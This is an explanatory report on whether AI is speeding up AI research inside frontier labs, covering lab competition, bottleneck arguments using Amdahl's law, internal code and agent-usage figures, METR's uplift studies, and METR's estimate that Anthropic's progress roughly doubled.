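A short lead does not solve this problem, since a lab can charge extra only until its rivals catch up. Patel suggested to Amodei that a lab that stopped training new models would be profitable for about two months. In Patel's interview *Satya Nadella*, Microsoft's chief executive said that a company that sells models "may have a winner's curse", because the product of all its work and innovation is "one copy away" from becoming a commodity. *RSI for AI* (Shope, 2026) compares labs that can prevent distillation to drug companies with a patent, and one of them may take most of the market. If labs cannot prevent it, rivals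 can sell the equivalent of generic drugs without having paid for the original research.

Amodei replied to Patel that the cost of entry will keep the number of labs small. In a Cournot equilibrium, where a few firms each decide how much to produce, prices stay above cost even if the products are identical. Suppose the most anyone would pay for a unit of AI work is $10, it costs $2 to supply, and demand rises steadily as the price falls. A monopolist would charge $6. With three equal firms the price would be $4, and with nine it would be $2.80. Amodei compared the AI industry to cloud computing, where three or four companies make reasonable profits from very similar services. He thinks models differ more than cloud services do.

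He and the pessimists disagree mainly about how labs compete. If every lab had enough spare chips to serve the whole market, even two labs with identical models could push the price down to cost. If chips are scarce, a lab already at capacity gains nothing by cutting its price. Chips have been scarce so far. Taboga reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions within days of releasing Kimi K3 because it could not serve everyone who wanted it. Amodei conceded that the labs could lose their advantage if AI models can build other AI models by themselves. That ability could spread through the whole economy and leave companies in every industry with little protection from competitors.

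Prices so far give mixed evidence. A price index from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, shows that the price of language models of a given quality fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. Running costs also fell, so this does not show that margins shrank. R1 cost $2.19 per million tokens of output when OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. Kimi K3's discount was much smaller, at $15 compared with $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and because K3 used many tokens, running a standard set of tests on it cost only 29% less. K3's arrival as another near-frontier model did not push prices close to those of the cheapest models.

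Taboga concludes that open-weight models shift profits within the industry rather than eliminating them. Customers pay for the software around a model, its connections to their own systems, and a supplier they can hold to a contract. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where changing models is easy, the closed models of the four leading American labs fell from 64% of usage in January 2025 to 23% in July 2026. Their usage still grew nearly fortyfold, but the total market grew faster. Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects offers one explanation for why customers keep paying for closed models. Once an open model can do a task, its cost drops sharply, but the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up".

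Anthropic's accounts do not yet show profits disappearing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, an analysis of the company's pre-IPO filing, Mowshowitz (2026) reports positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of 2026. Anthropic's revenue was 2.08 times its spending on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter and 1.72 times in the third, according to the research firm Sacra. Anthropic attributed the drop mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term compute, which fits Amodei's view that capacity is scarce better than it fits a price war. Even so, as Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement.

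## The view that bottlenecks will keep progress steady

On the third view, progress speeds up once as AI takes over much of the work of building models, then stays near the new pace because the parts of the job that AI has not sped up limit it. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert made this case in March 2026 in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. He thinks recursive self-improvement rests on three assumptions: models can keep improving themselves, each improvement is bigger than the last, and the process loses no efficiency. He agrees that models are becoming central to the work, but expects friction to undermine all three assumptions, so that progress will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight.

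Steady progress can still be fast. Lambert expected 2026 to feel like a huge step, and he thought AI might soon be able to replace most remote workers.

Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, sees AI assistance mainly as a tool for sustaining progress, partly because further progress takes more and more compute. Scaling laws, which relate a model's error to the compute used to train it, imply that each further improvement of the same size takes several times as much compute. Suppose ten more index points always take ten times the effective compute. A lab then needs its effective compute to grow tenfold every year just to keep gaining ten points a year.

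### Where the losses come from

Agents are best at research that has a single number to improve. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, for example, lets agents run experiments to lower a model's test loss, its error on text it was not trained on. But a model with a lower loss isn't always more useful, and the best researchers have to improve many things at once. Lambert thinks over 90% of the challenge in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant, is gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance without making the model worse at other things. He remembers similar hopes for AutoML, a set of methods for finding better model designs automatically. It was immensely hyped during his doctorate but never changed his job.

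Adding more agents also brings diminishing returns. A researcher who used to write code by hand gains a lot from directing three or four agents, and some people can make good use of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. Lambert expects diminishing returns even if AI models take over the planning, because similar models tend to produce similar solutions.

Money and office politics could also slow progress. The improvements that agents make today use less than $1 million of compute a day, while a frontier lab's research uses billions of dollars' worth, and its leaders must choose which projects get it. Lambert thinks this alone would slow progress only slightly, but he doubts that companies will let AI spend such sums without human involvement. He also doubts that labs preparing to go public can afford to keep devoting the same proportion of their growing compute to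 research.

### Amdahl's law

Lambert illustrates the limit on parallel agents with Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967. Adding processors speeds up only the part of a program that they can share, so the rest limits the whole. The same arithmetic applies to any job in which only one part gets faster. If *w* is the share of the original time that AI speeds up, and *k* is how many times faster that part becomes, then

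speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − w) + w/k)

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks. Seven weeks go on writing code, fixing bugs and analysing results, and three go on choosing what to test, reviewing the work and waiting for training runs. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, that part takes 0.7 weeks and the whole project takes 3.7, which is 2.7 times faster than before. Even if AI did the first part instantly, the project would still take three weeks, so it could be at most about 3.3 times faster.

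Now suppose that each generation of models does its part of the work ten times faster than the one before:

| Model generation | Speed-up of AI's part | Project length (weeks) | Speed-up of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| First | 10 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| Second | 100 | 3.07 | 3.26 |
| Third | 1,000 | 3.01 | 3.33 |

If progress is proportional to research speed, a lab that gained 20 index points a year without AI would gain 54 a year with the first generation of AI, 65 with the second and 67 with the third. The AI in this example does improve itself, since each generation speeds up work on the next, but the feedback rate soon falls almost to zero.

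### Bottlenecks inside the labs

Anthropic has already run into this problem. As Claude produced more code, human review became a new bottleneck, and staff working with the models came up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company could pursue. Review may be a tighter limit than the ten-week example suggests. In that example, the work that AI does not speed up always takes three weeks, but in practice review can take longer as AI produces more code. Code output has also surged well beyond the labs. GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software, received about a billion code changes in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, and it has been working hard to add capacity.

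OpenAI likewise expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. Setting direction seems to be one of them. In August 2026, high-level planning was still a minimal part of what its researchers' agents produced, although the agents were doing more of every kind of research work. Humans also had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully over six months.

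Better tools may not remove the need for human judgement. Lambert expects the cycle of designing and testing experiments to become ten times faster soon, but he doesn't expect the same speedup in forming hypotheses and building intuition. He points out that much of science is communicating with colleagues and agreeing on standards. He thinks people will get only slightly better at understanding results, however much the tools improve.

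Other limits are physical. Anthropic says chip production, electricity grid expansion and the bandwidth between chips could constrain progress, although it thinks a stall is unlikely. A full training run also takes weeks or months, and a lab that shortens it as Aschenbrenner suggested gives up some of the capability that its efficiency gains could have produced.

Compute for experiments could limit progress even if thinking were abundant. Interviewers for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five researchers at leading AI companies to imagine 30 digital copies of each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The report concluded that even with 900 times as much thinking, experiment compute would probably still hold back progress.

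### Can labs remove the bottlenecks?

One reader of Lambert's essay asked on Interconnects whether the friction is fixed or "just today's bottleneck". Labs are already automating some of it. Claude now checks proposed changes to Anthropic's code before they go in. Anthropic tested this on past changes and found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier claude.ai incidents. Engineers had missed these bugs, so Claude is a useful second reviewer, but the result does not show that people can stop reviewing. At OpenAI, agents have become so good at fixing problems with research infrastructure that fewer researchers attend other teams' help sessions, and one team has stopped holding them.

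In Amdahl's formula, automating a bottleneck raises *w*, the share of the work that AI speeds up. Suppose AI takes over two of the three remaining weeks of work in the example and does that work ten times faster too. The project now takes 1.9 weeks, 5.3 times faster than without AI, and the maximum speed-up rises from 3.3 to 10. Making AI another ten times faster at the original seven weeks of work would have raised the speed-up only to 3.26. Progress can therefore keep accelerating if each generation of models takes over enough of what people still do.

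Labs can also work around a bottleneck. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing power used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Researchers made up for about 85% of the drop by moving computing power to other models, though the replacement experiments may have been less valuable.

Amdahl's law also assumes that one kind of work cannot substitute for another. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that Anthropic's coding figures contradict this, although some of his colleagues disagree with his analysis. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. If coding then took no time, they would have twice as much time for other work, so they could use only twice as much code. Anthropic's staff were producing eight times as much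 code, which would be possible with fixed proportions only if coding had once taken at least seven-eighths of their time.

Kwa concludes that coding can partly replace other work. A researcher might test five ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to test. In the Cobb–Douglas formula, which economists commonly use for two inputs that can partly replace each other, the speed-up of the whole is *k* to the power *w*. For the ten-week project, this gives a speed-up of 5 when AI makes its part ten times faster and 25 when it makes it a hundred times faster, with no upper limit. The eightfold figure is weak evidence that coding can partly replace other work, because AI often writes longer code than people do. Kwa's rough correction for length reduces the figure to 4.4, which is still above two, but some of the extra code may have little value.

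### How much judgement progress needs

Anthropic's main reply is that AI rarely advances through flashes of insight. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is good at this kind of work. Even if Claude never learns to choose good problems, Anthropic argues, people could concentrate on setting direction, which it estimates is less than 10% of the work, and each person could direct far more research.

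By Amdahl's law, if setting direction is 5% of the work and AI does the rest instantly, research goes 20 times faster, or 100 times faster if setting direction is 1%. Either limit would eventually stop the "compounding acceleration" that Anthropic expects, unless AI also learned to set direction. But both limits are high enough that progress could accelerate a great deal first.

Lambert puts more weight on the rare big ideas. He expects AI to automate engineering and then basic model research, such as choosing architectures and settings, but sees no obvious next step after that. The industry would become extremely good at improving what it already has, but new kinds of AI, such as models that keep learning after training, would still need new ideas. He regards progress in mathematics, such as the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, as an exception. In his view, current methods can solve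 problems that people know how to state, but they do not carry over well to harder, unfamiliar problems in fields where people can only partly check the answers.

In an experiment published in April 2026, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The agents showed good judgement about how to reach a goal they were given, but Lambert's doubts are mostly about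 choosing the goals.

Much of the disagreement is about timing. In a podcast that Lambert summarises, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, estimates that AI will make AI researchers ten times as productive in about two years. Charlie O'Neill, another guest, expects it to take five to ten years, because people will still have to absorb information and decide which experiment to run next. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports a similar split. Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, gives it more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

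### What this view predicts for rivals

If bottlenecks dominate, a better in-house model gives a lab only a small advantage. In the ten-week example, a lab whose AI does its part a hundred times faster than people finishes projects only about 20% faster than a lab whose AI does it ten times faster. When a better model speeds up research so little, a rival with equal resources can shrink a purely technical lead even if it learns from the leader slowly.

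Differences in resources would last longer. The labs with the most chips, electricity, money and good researchers should be in front, and their lead should stay fairly constant in both points and months. This fits Lambert's description of an oligopoly of two or perhaps three labs with the best models and the means to build the next ones. Anthropic suggests that spotting and fixing bottlenecks may become the most important skill for any organisation. If so, a well-run lab could get ahead of one with similar resources. A lab could also get ahead if its researchers have the next big idea.

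Faster progress does not by itself count against this view. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) responds that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. But one doubling is well below the ceiling of 3.3 in the example, and it could be the one-time speedup that the bottleneck view expects.

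Further doublings would be much harder to reconcile with the view, especially if they came after AI already wrote nearly all the code and without faster growth in compute. Labs might see signs before outsiders do. In Lambert (2026), *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness*, JS Denain of Epoch AI suggests that one early sign would be a sharp rise in the compute multipliers a lab's teams find. He does not think the labs' published figures are strong evidence that self-sustaining acceleration is imminent. Lambert would move away from the steady view if AI made a foundational breakthrough that required imagination.

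## Whether AI is already speeding up research inside the labs

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on how their researchers use AI. Anthropic's engineers clearly write far more code than they did a year or two ago, and OpenAI's researchers run more experiments. It is harder to tell how much more research gets done. By most careful estimates, AI multiplies a researcher's output by between 1.4 and 3. But these estimates come from surveys and calculations rather than controlled trials, and hardly any of the published figures are about discoveries.

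### More code and more experiments

Anthropic counts the lines of code each engineer merges into its codebase. The number barely changed from 2021 to 2024, then began to climb in 2025, once Claude could run code as well as suggest it. Kwa puts it at 2.5 times the earlier level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026, when staff were starting to use Mythos Preview. By the second quarter, it had reached eight times that level.

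Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code but not its quality. Some of the extra code goes into work that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But without Claude the company would probably have put up with the errors, so the fixes did not save four years of anyone's time.

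OpenAI measures how long its agents run in agent-workdays, each equal to eight hours of running time. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, its agents had run for less time in total than its people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the August figure means 24.8 agent-hours per human working day, often with several agents running at once, and does not show that output has risen 3.1-fold. An hour an agent spends on a dead end counts as much as an hour spent finding a serious bug. By October the average was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

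OpenAI also values this usage at the prices it charges outside customers. The median researcher used more than $600 a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. The October rate would come to about $600,000 over a working year. In August the top tenth of researchers each used more than $7,000 a day, and Udinmwen reports bills of up to $23,000. These prices differ from what the computing costs OpenAI, and switching to a more expensive model raises the figures even if the agents do no more work. Still, OpenAI could sell that capacity or use it for experiments, so it must think the agents are worth a good deal.

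The number of experiments is a more direct measure of research speed. Among OpenAI researchers who run experiments, the number per person was higher in August 2026 than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, and it rose along with the use of Codex. However, OpenAI's supply of chips also grew a lot over that period, and researchers with more chips can run more experiments without any help from AI. Comparing researchers who have similar amounts of compute but use agents to different degrees would help separate the two causes.

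Outsiders can check some of this because OpenAI develops Codex in public. Epoch AI asked three AI models to estimate how long each change to the Codex code would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, then added up the estimates for 41 core contributors. In the second quarter of 2026, on 8% of their working days, a contributor's changes added up to at least 24 hours of work, more than anyone could do by hand in a day. The share was 2% a year earlier, though that was only two days out of 101, and about 1% in the second half of 2025, so most of the rise came in 2026, as at Anthropic.

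These estimates are rough. For a typical change, the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch treats its result as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently. The contributors were also writing product software, which is only part of what AI researchers do.

*Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) describes research by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, who found that AI raised the number of lines of code more than tenfold but had a far smaller effect on the number of software releases. If AI research is like software in general, eight times as much code may produce only a modest increase in methods good enough to go into a training run.

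### How well agents do the work

The clearest evidence of improvement comes from a test that Anthropic repeats with every new model. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and must speed it up as much as it can, and the faster version still has to pass the original correctness tests. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

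The starting code is always the same, so the test allows fair comparisons among models and between models and people. The figure of 52 means little by itself because it depends on how much the starting code can be improved, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a real-world training speed-up. Engineers have probably already removed most of the obvious waste from the code that trains frontier models.

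OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed without help doubled from 23% to 46%, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. But as The Rundown AI notes, the mix of tasks changed over those months, so some of the gain may come from researchers learning what to delegate. Suppose agents always complete 60% of debugging tasks and 10% of design tasks. If debugging grew from 26% to 72% of the tasks researchers delegate, the overall success rate would rise from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents.

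The mix of tasks may also have shifted the other way. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were delegating more high-level and long tasks than before, which would tend to lower the success rate. Models have become much better at Anthropic's fixed test, so the agents have probably improved, but these percentages don't measure by how much.

Success also depends heavily on the type of work, as the following figures from the two companies show:

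| Work | Result | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| Checking training runs (OpenAI) | 79% | Passing the check |
| Tasks of two to four hours (OpenAI) | 46% | Finishing without human help |
| Tasks of four to eight hours (OpenAI) | 35% | Finishing without human help |
| Complex coding on inference software (OpenAI) | 25% | Completing the task |
| The most open-ended coding sessions (Anthropic) | 76% | A Claude judge saw clear success with no corrections needed |
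| Choosing a next step where the researcher had gone wrong (Anthropic) | 64% | A Claude judge preferred the model's choice |
| Choosing a next step where the researcher had done well (Anthropic) | About 20% | A Claude judge preferred the model's choice |

Anthropic and OpenAI used different tasks and definitions of success, so Anthropic's 76% and OpenAI's 46% don't show that Anthropic's agents are better. Anthropic's figure rose 50 percentage points in six months, which does show fast improvement within the company. At OpenAI, success rates differ so much between monitoring a run and writing complex inference code that a research manager can learn very little about any particular job from the average.

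The two results on choosing a next step suggest that researchers still made better choices than models overall in the spring. On the moments where researchers had gone wrong, the models' success rate rose from 51% with Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, to 64% with Mythos Preview in April 2026. If these moments and the ones where researchers had done well are typical of all such decisions, Mythos Preview would make the better choice more than half the time only if researchers chose well in less than about a third of cases. Experienced researchers presumably do better than that.

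Anthropic's agents also did far better than two researchers on the problem of supervising a stronger model with a weaker one, but the agents worked for 800 hours in total, while the two researchers worked for a week, or roughly 80 hours between them. The agents' work cost $18,000, which is only $22.50 an hour, and a lab can start another team of agents far more easily than it can hire two more researchers. The comparison is a good guide to what a lab can buy when it has a clear question and a way to score the answers, though it doesn't show much about how an agent compares with a person hour for hour.

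### Why researchers' own estimates need checking

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR had shown how badly people can misjudge how much AI helps them.

METR's evidence came from a trial in early 2025, in which experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer (METR, 2026). The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, an error of around 40 percentage points. The slowdown is out of date, because the AI tools were much weaker then and the developers had little practice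 with them. But there is no obvious reason to think people have become much better at judging how long a task would have taken without AI.

METR tried to update the result with a second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. In February 2026 METR concluded that the data were an unreliable guide to AI's effect, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI.

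This kind of selection can hide most of a speed-up. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts eight of them to nine hours each and the other two to one hour each, so all ten take 74 hours instead of 100, a saving of 26%. If the developer keeps the two easiest tasks for AI out of the trial, the researchers measure a saving of only 10%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR thinks its estimates are probably too low, but it cannot say by how much.

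People's reluctance to give up AI is evidence that it helps them, though they may also enjoy using it. The trial failed because AI had become so popular, and the same problem would be worse inside a frontier lab, where almost nobody writes code by hand any more.

METR then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and published the results in May. Earlier surveys had mostly asked about speed. METR also asked about value, meaning how much more useful AI made people's work. The median estimate was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on how METR worded the question.

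The two differ because people choose different tasks when they have AI. A separate METR note, *Task Substitution and Uplift*, distinguishes between uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in value. Suppose an analysis would take a researcher a 40-hour week without AI. With AI, it takes 30 hours, and she uses the other ten to build a dashboard that would have taken 90 hours without AI.

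- On the old task, she is 40/30 = 1.3 times as fast.
- Her week's work would have taken 130 hours without AI, so on the new set of tasks she is 130/40 = 3.3 times as fast.
- If the dashboard is worth as much to the project as 20 hours of her ordinary work, the value of her week has risen by a factor of 60/40 = 1.5.

METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys give something like the second figure, in which case the fourfold estimate overstates research progress.

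METR's survey has problems of its own. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and METR did not systematically survey staff at the leading labs. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trials, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see the public output of two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating.

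According to The Rundown AI, the median respondent in OpenAI's survey of 101 people would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months' access to frontier agents. If a team of six with agents is as good as a team of ten without them, each person is worth about 1.7 times as much with agents. The true factor would be lower if losing 40% of its people reduces a team's output by less than 40%. The 1.7 figure is close to METR's range for value, although the trade was hypothetical.

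A newer experiment gave every participant the same task, which avoids the problem of developers holding tasks back. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning (training an existing model further for a particular purpose). Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

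Because researchers were randomly assigned a model, this trial is better evidence than a survey would be that newer models help researchers more than older ones. But everyone in the trial had AI, so it doesn't show how much faster they worked than people without it. It was also a pilot with only one task, improving a single number, which is the sort of work that suits agents best. A lab therefore can't use the result to estimate how much a new model would speed up the rest of its research.

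### What eight times as much code implies

Kwa also used the Cobb–Douglas formula to work out researchers' output from Anthropic's code figures, without asking anyone for an opinion. If coding used to take a share *β* of their time and they now produce *M* times as much code, their output rises by a factor of *M* to the power *β*. He assumed that coding had taken about half their time (*β* = 0.5) and that AI gave them no help with anything else. With *M* at 8, their output rises by a factor of 2.83. The result depends heavily on *β*, and would be 1.9 if coding took 30% of their time and 4.3 if it took 70%.

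Cobb–Douglas also assumes a particular answer to how easily extra code can replace other work, such as thinking and discussing results. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. It is zero if research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, and higher if one can more easily replace the other. Kwa found that the answer hardly depends on it:

| Elasticity of substitution (*σ*) | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Rise in researcher's output |
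|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

If code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers would write eight times as much only if coding had become extremely quick, which would also leave them much more time for everything else. If code is a good replacement, they would spend nearly all their time on it and could produce eight times as much with a smaller speed-up. Anthropic could help narrow down the size of the speed-up by publishing how its researchers now divide their time.

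The quality of the extra code is a bigger uncertainty. AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and allowing for this lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. His correction for the length of AI-written code lowers it further, to between 1.8 and 2.1. That correction is rough because it comes from METR's 2025 trial, in which developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI.

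Researchers may also write code because it has become easy or fun rather than because the project needs it. Kwa's colleagues at METR have built a tool to visualise the dependencies between a project's tasks, and have redone a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. If work like this makes up much of the increase, the true gain could be below 2. But if AI also made researchers 1.3 times as productive at everything besides coding, the basic estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa considers about 2.5 a reasonable central estimate.

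Anthropic's assessment sounds much lower. In April 2026 the company said that AI was "well short" of doubling the overall pace of its progress. The two estimates may be compatible, because progress depends on both compute and researchers. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research. It calculates the speed-up of research and development as the speed-up of labour to the power 0.55, multiplied by the growth in compute to the power 0.45. Under this rule, if compute stays constant, researchers who are 2.83 times as productive make overall progress only 1.77 times as fast. To double the pace, they would have to be about 3.5 times as productive.

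### From activity to discoveries

A lab could write much more code without finding better ideas. Anthropic has started to publish the share of its research that AI performs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes this share as one of three measurements, along with how well people oversee the company's agents and how it divides its compute. Anthropic also plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations monitor such figures, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams.

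By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad request, under human supervision. The Rundown AI explains that Anthropic weights each task by human working time and relies partly on Claude to rate the tasks. If the AI-led work took people no time and the rest went at its old speed, Amdahl's law would give an overall speed-up of only 1.35 times. The actual effect could be smaller, because people still supervise that work, or larger, because AI also helps with the other 74%. The measure covers only who did the work, so a lab could have AI lead most of its routine tasks while people still had all the important ideas.

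OpenAI's interviews with its researchers are among the few published sources on where research ideas come from. Interviewees said people came up with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra's development. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. That would be a real contribution to a frontier model, but OpenAI has not shown how much those insights improved it or what people contributed to them. Interviewees still criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop", low-quality output that someone has to sort through. But one researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

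Outside tests suggest that AI cannot yet fully automate AI research and development (R&D). *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) answers "No", based on early results from Epoch AI's InnovationEval. METR (2026) found Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to verify, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI R&D. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

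The most useful evidence would be the early sign Denain suggested, a sharp rise in the compute multipliers a lab finds, together with a record of whether a person or an agent first thought of each one. But publishing such a record in detail would show rivals where to look. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its redactions from METR's assessment, saying they were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Outsiders therefore have to judge the pace of discovery mainly from how quickly the finished models improve.

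## Whether capability is growing faster, and how much of that AI explains

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most thorough outside measurement of one lab's progress. Most of the staff who worked on it concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Other measures also show capability growing faster. It is far less certain how much of the change comes from AI. A new training method and slow progress in the earlier period could explain part of it, and Anthropic has kept the most useful evidence private.

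### What METR found at Anthropic

METR had access to Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

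METR saw benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had not released, but did not ask to try them. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that an unreleased model can still be dated by the day it became available to most Anthropic employees. With those dates, METR could put private and public models on one timeline.

The scores come from the AECI, which the technical note *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To look for acceleration, an analyst fits one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it, then divides the second slope by the first. With the break at October 2025, METR got a ratio of 1.9. The new line rises by about 29 points a year, so the old one must have risen by about 15. Anthropic therefore made roughly as much progress in one year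 as it had previously made in two.

METR's 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The assumptions behind the analysis matter more. Because the index has no natural unit, an analyst has to assume how task difficulty is distributed. For example, a lab might gain 10 points in each of two years under one assumption. If the analyst instead assumes that the harder tasks are twice as far apart, the second year's gain becomes 20 points and the rate of progress seems to have doubled, even though the models' answers are the same. METR's alternative assumptions gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well.

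The public scores alone are therefore consistent with either almost no acceleration or a near tripling of the pace. METR's judgement that the pace has doubled also rests on evidence that Anthropic redacted. Even with that evidence, METR would not have been surprised by a speedup close to 1.3 or 3 times. The redacted material includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast methods are improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Publishing it might not settle the matter. METR cautions that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together.

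Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said they protected commercially sensitive details. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion.

METR does not seem to have hoped for or expected what it found. Mowshowitz points out that METR's team had not predicted a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. This makes a wishful reading of the private evidence less likely, but it does not replace seeing that evidence.

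### Why the figure falls to 1.4 with other labs included

When METR added models from all developers to the analysis, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations. The earlier figures may understate Anthropic's progress at that time, in which case Anthropic's true acceleration is smaller than 1.9. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case its scores better reflect real capability and 1.4 is too low.

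The difference matters for the question of who keeps the gain, but the two ratios cannot answer it by themselves. In the following invented example, Anthropic has two rivals, and the combined trend is simply the average of the three labs. The figures are points a year before and after the break:

| Case | Anthropic | Each rival | Average of the three | Rise in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic started slowly | 10, then 19 | 15.5, then 19 | 13.7, then 19 | 1.4 times |
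| Anthropic is pulling away | 10, then 19 | 10, then 11.5 | 10, then 14 | 1.4 times |

In both cases, Anthropic's pace rises to 1.9 times what it was, and the average pace to 1.4 times. Anthropic has only matched its rivals' pace in the first case, while in the second it gains 7.5 points a year on each of them. If rivals also tune their models to benchmarks, their real pace could differ from both cases.

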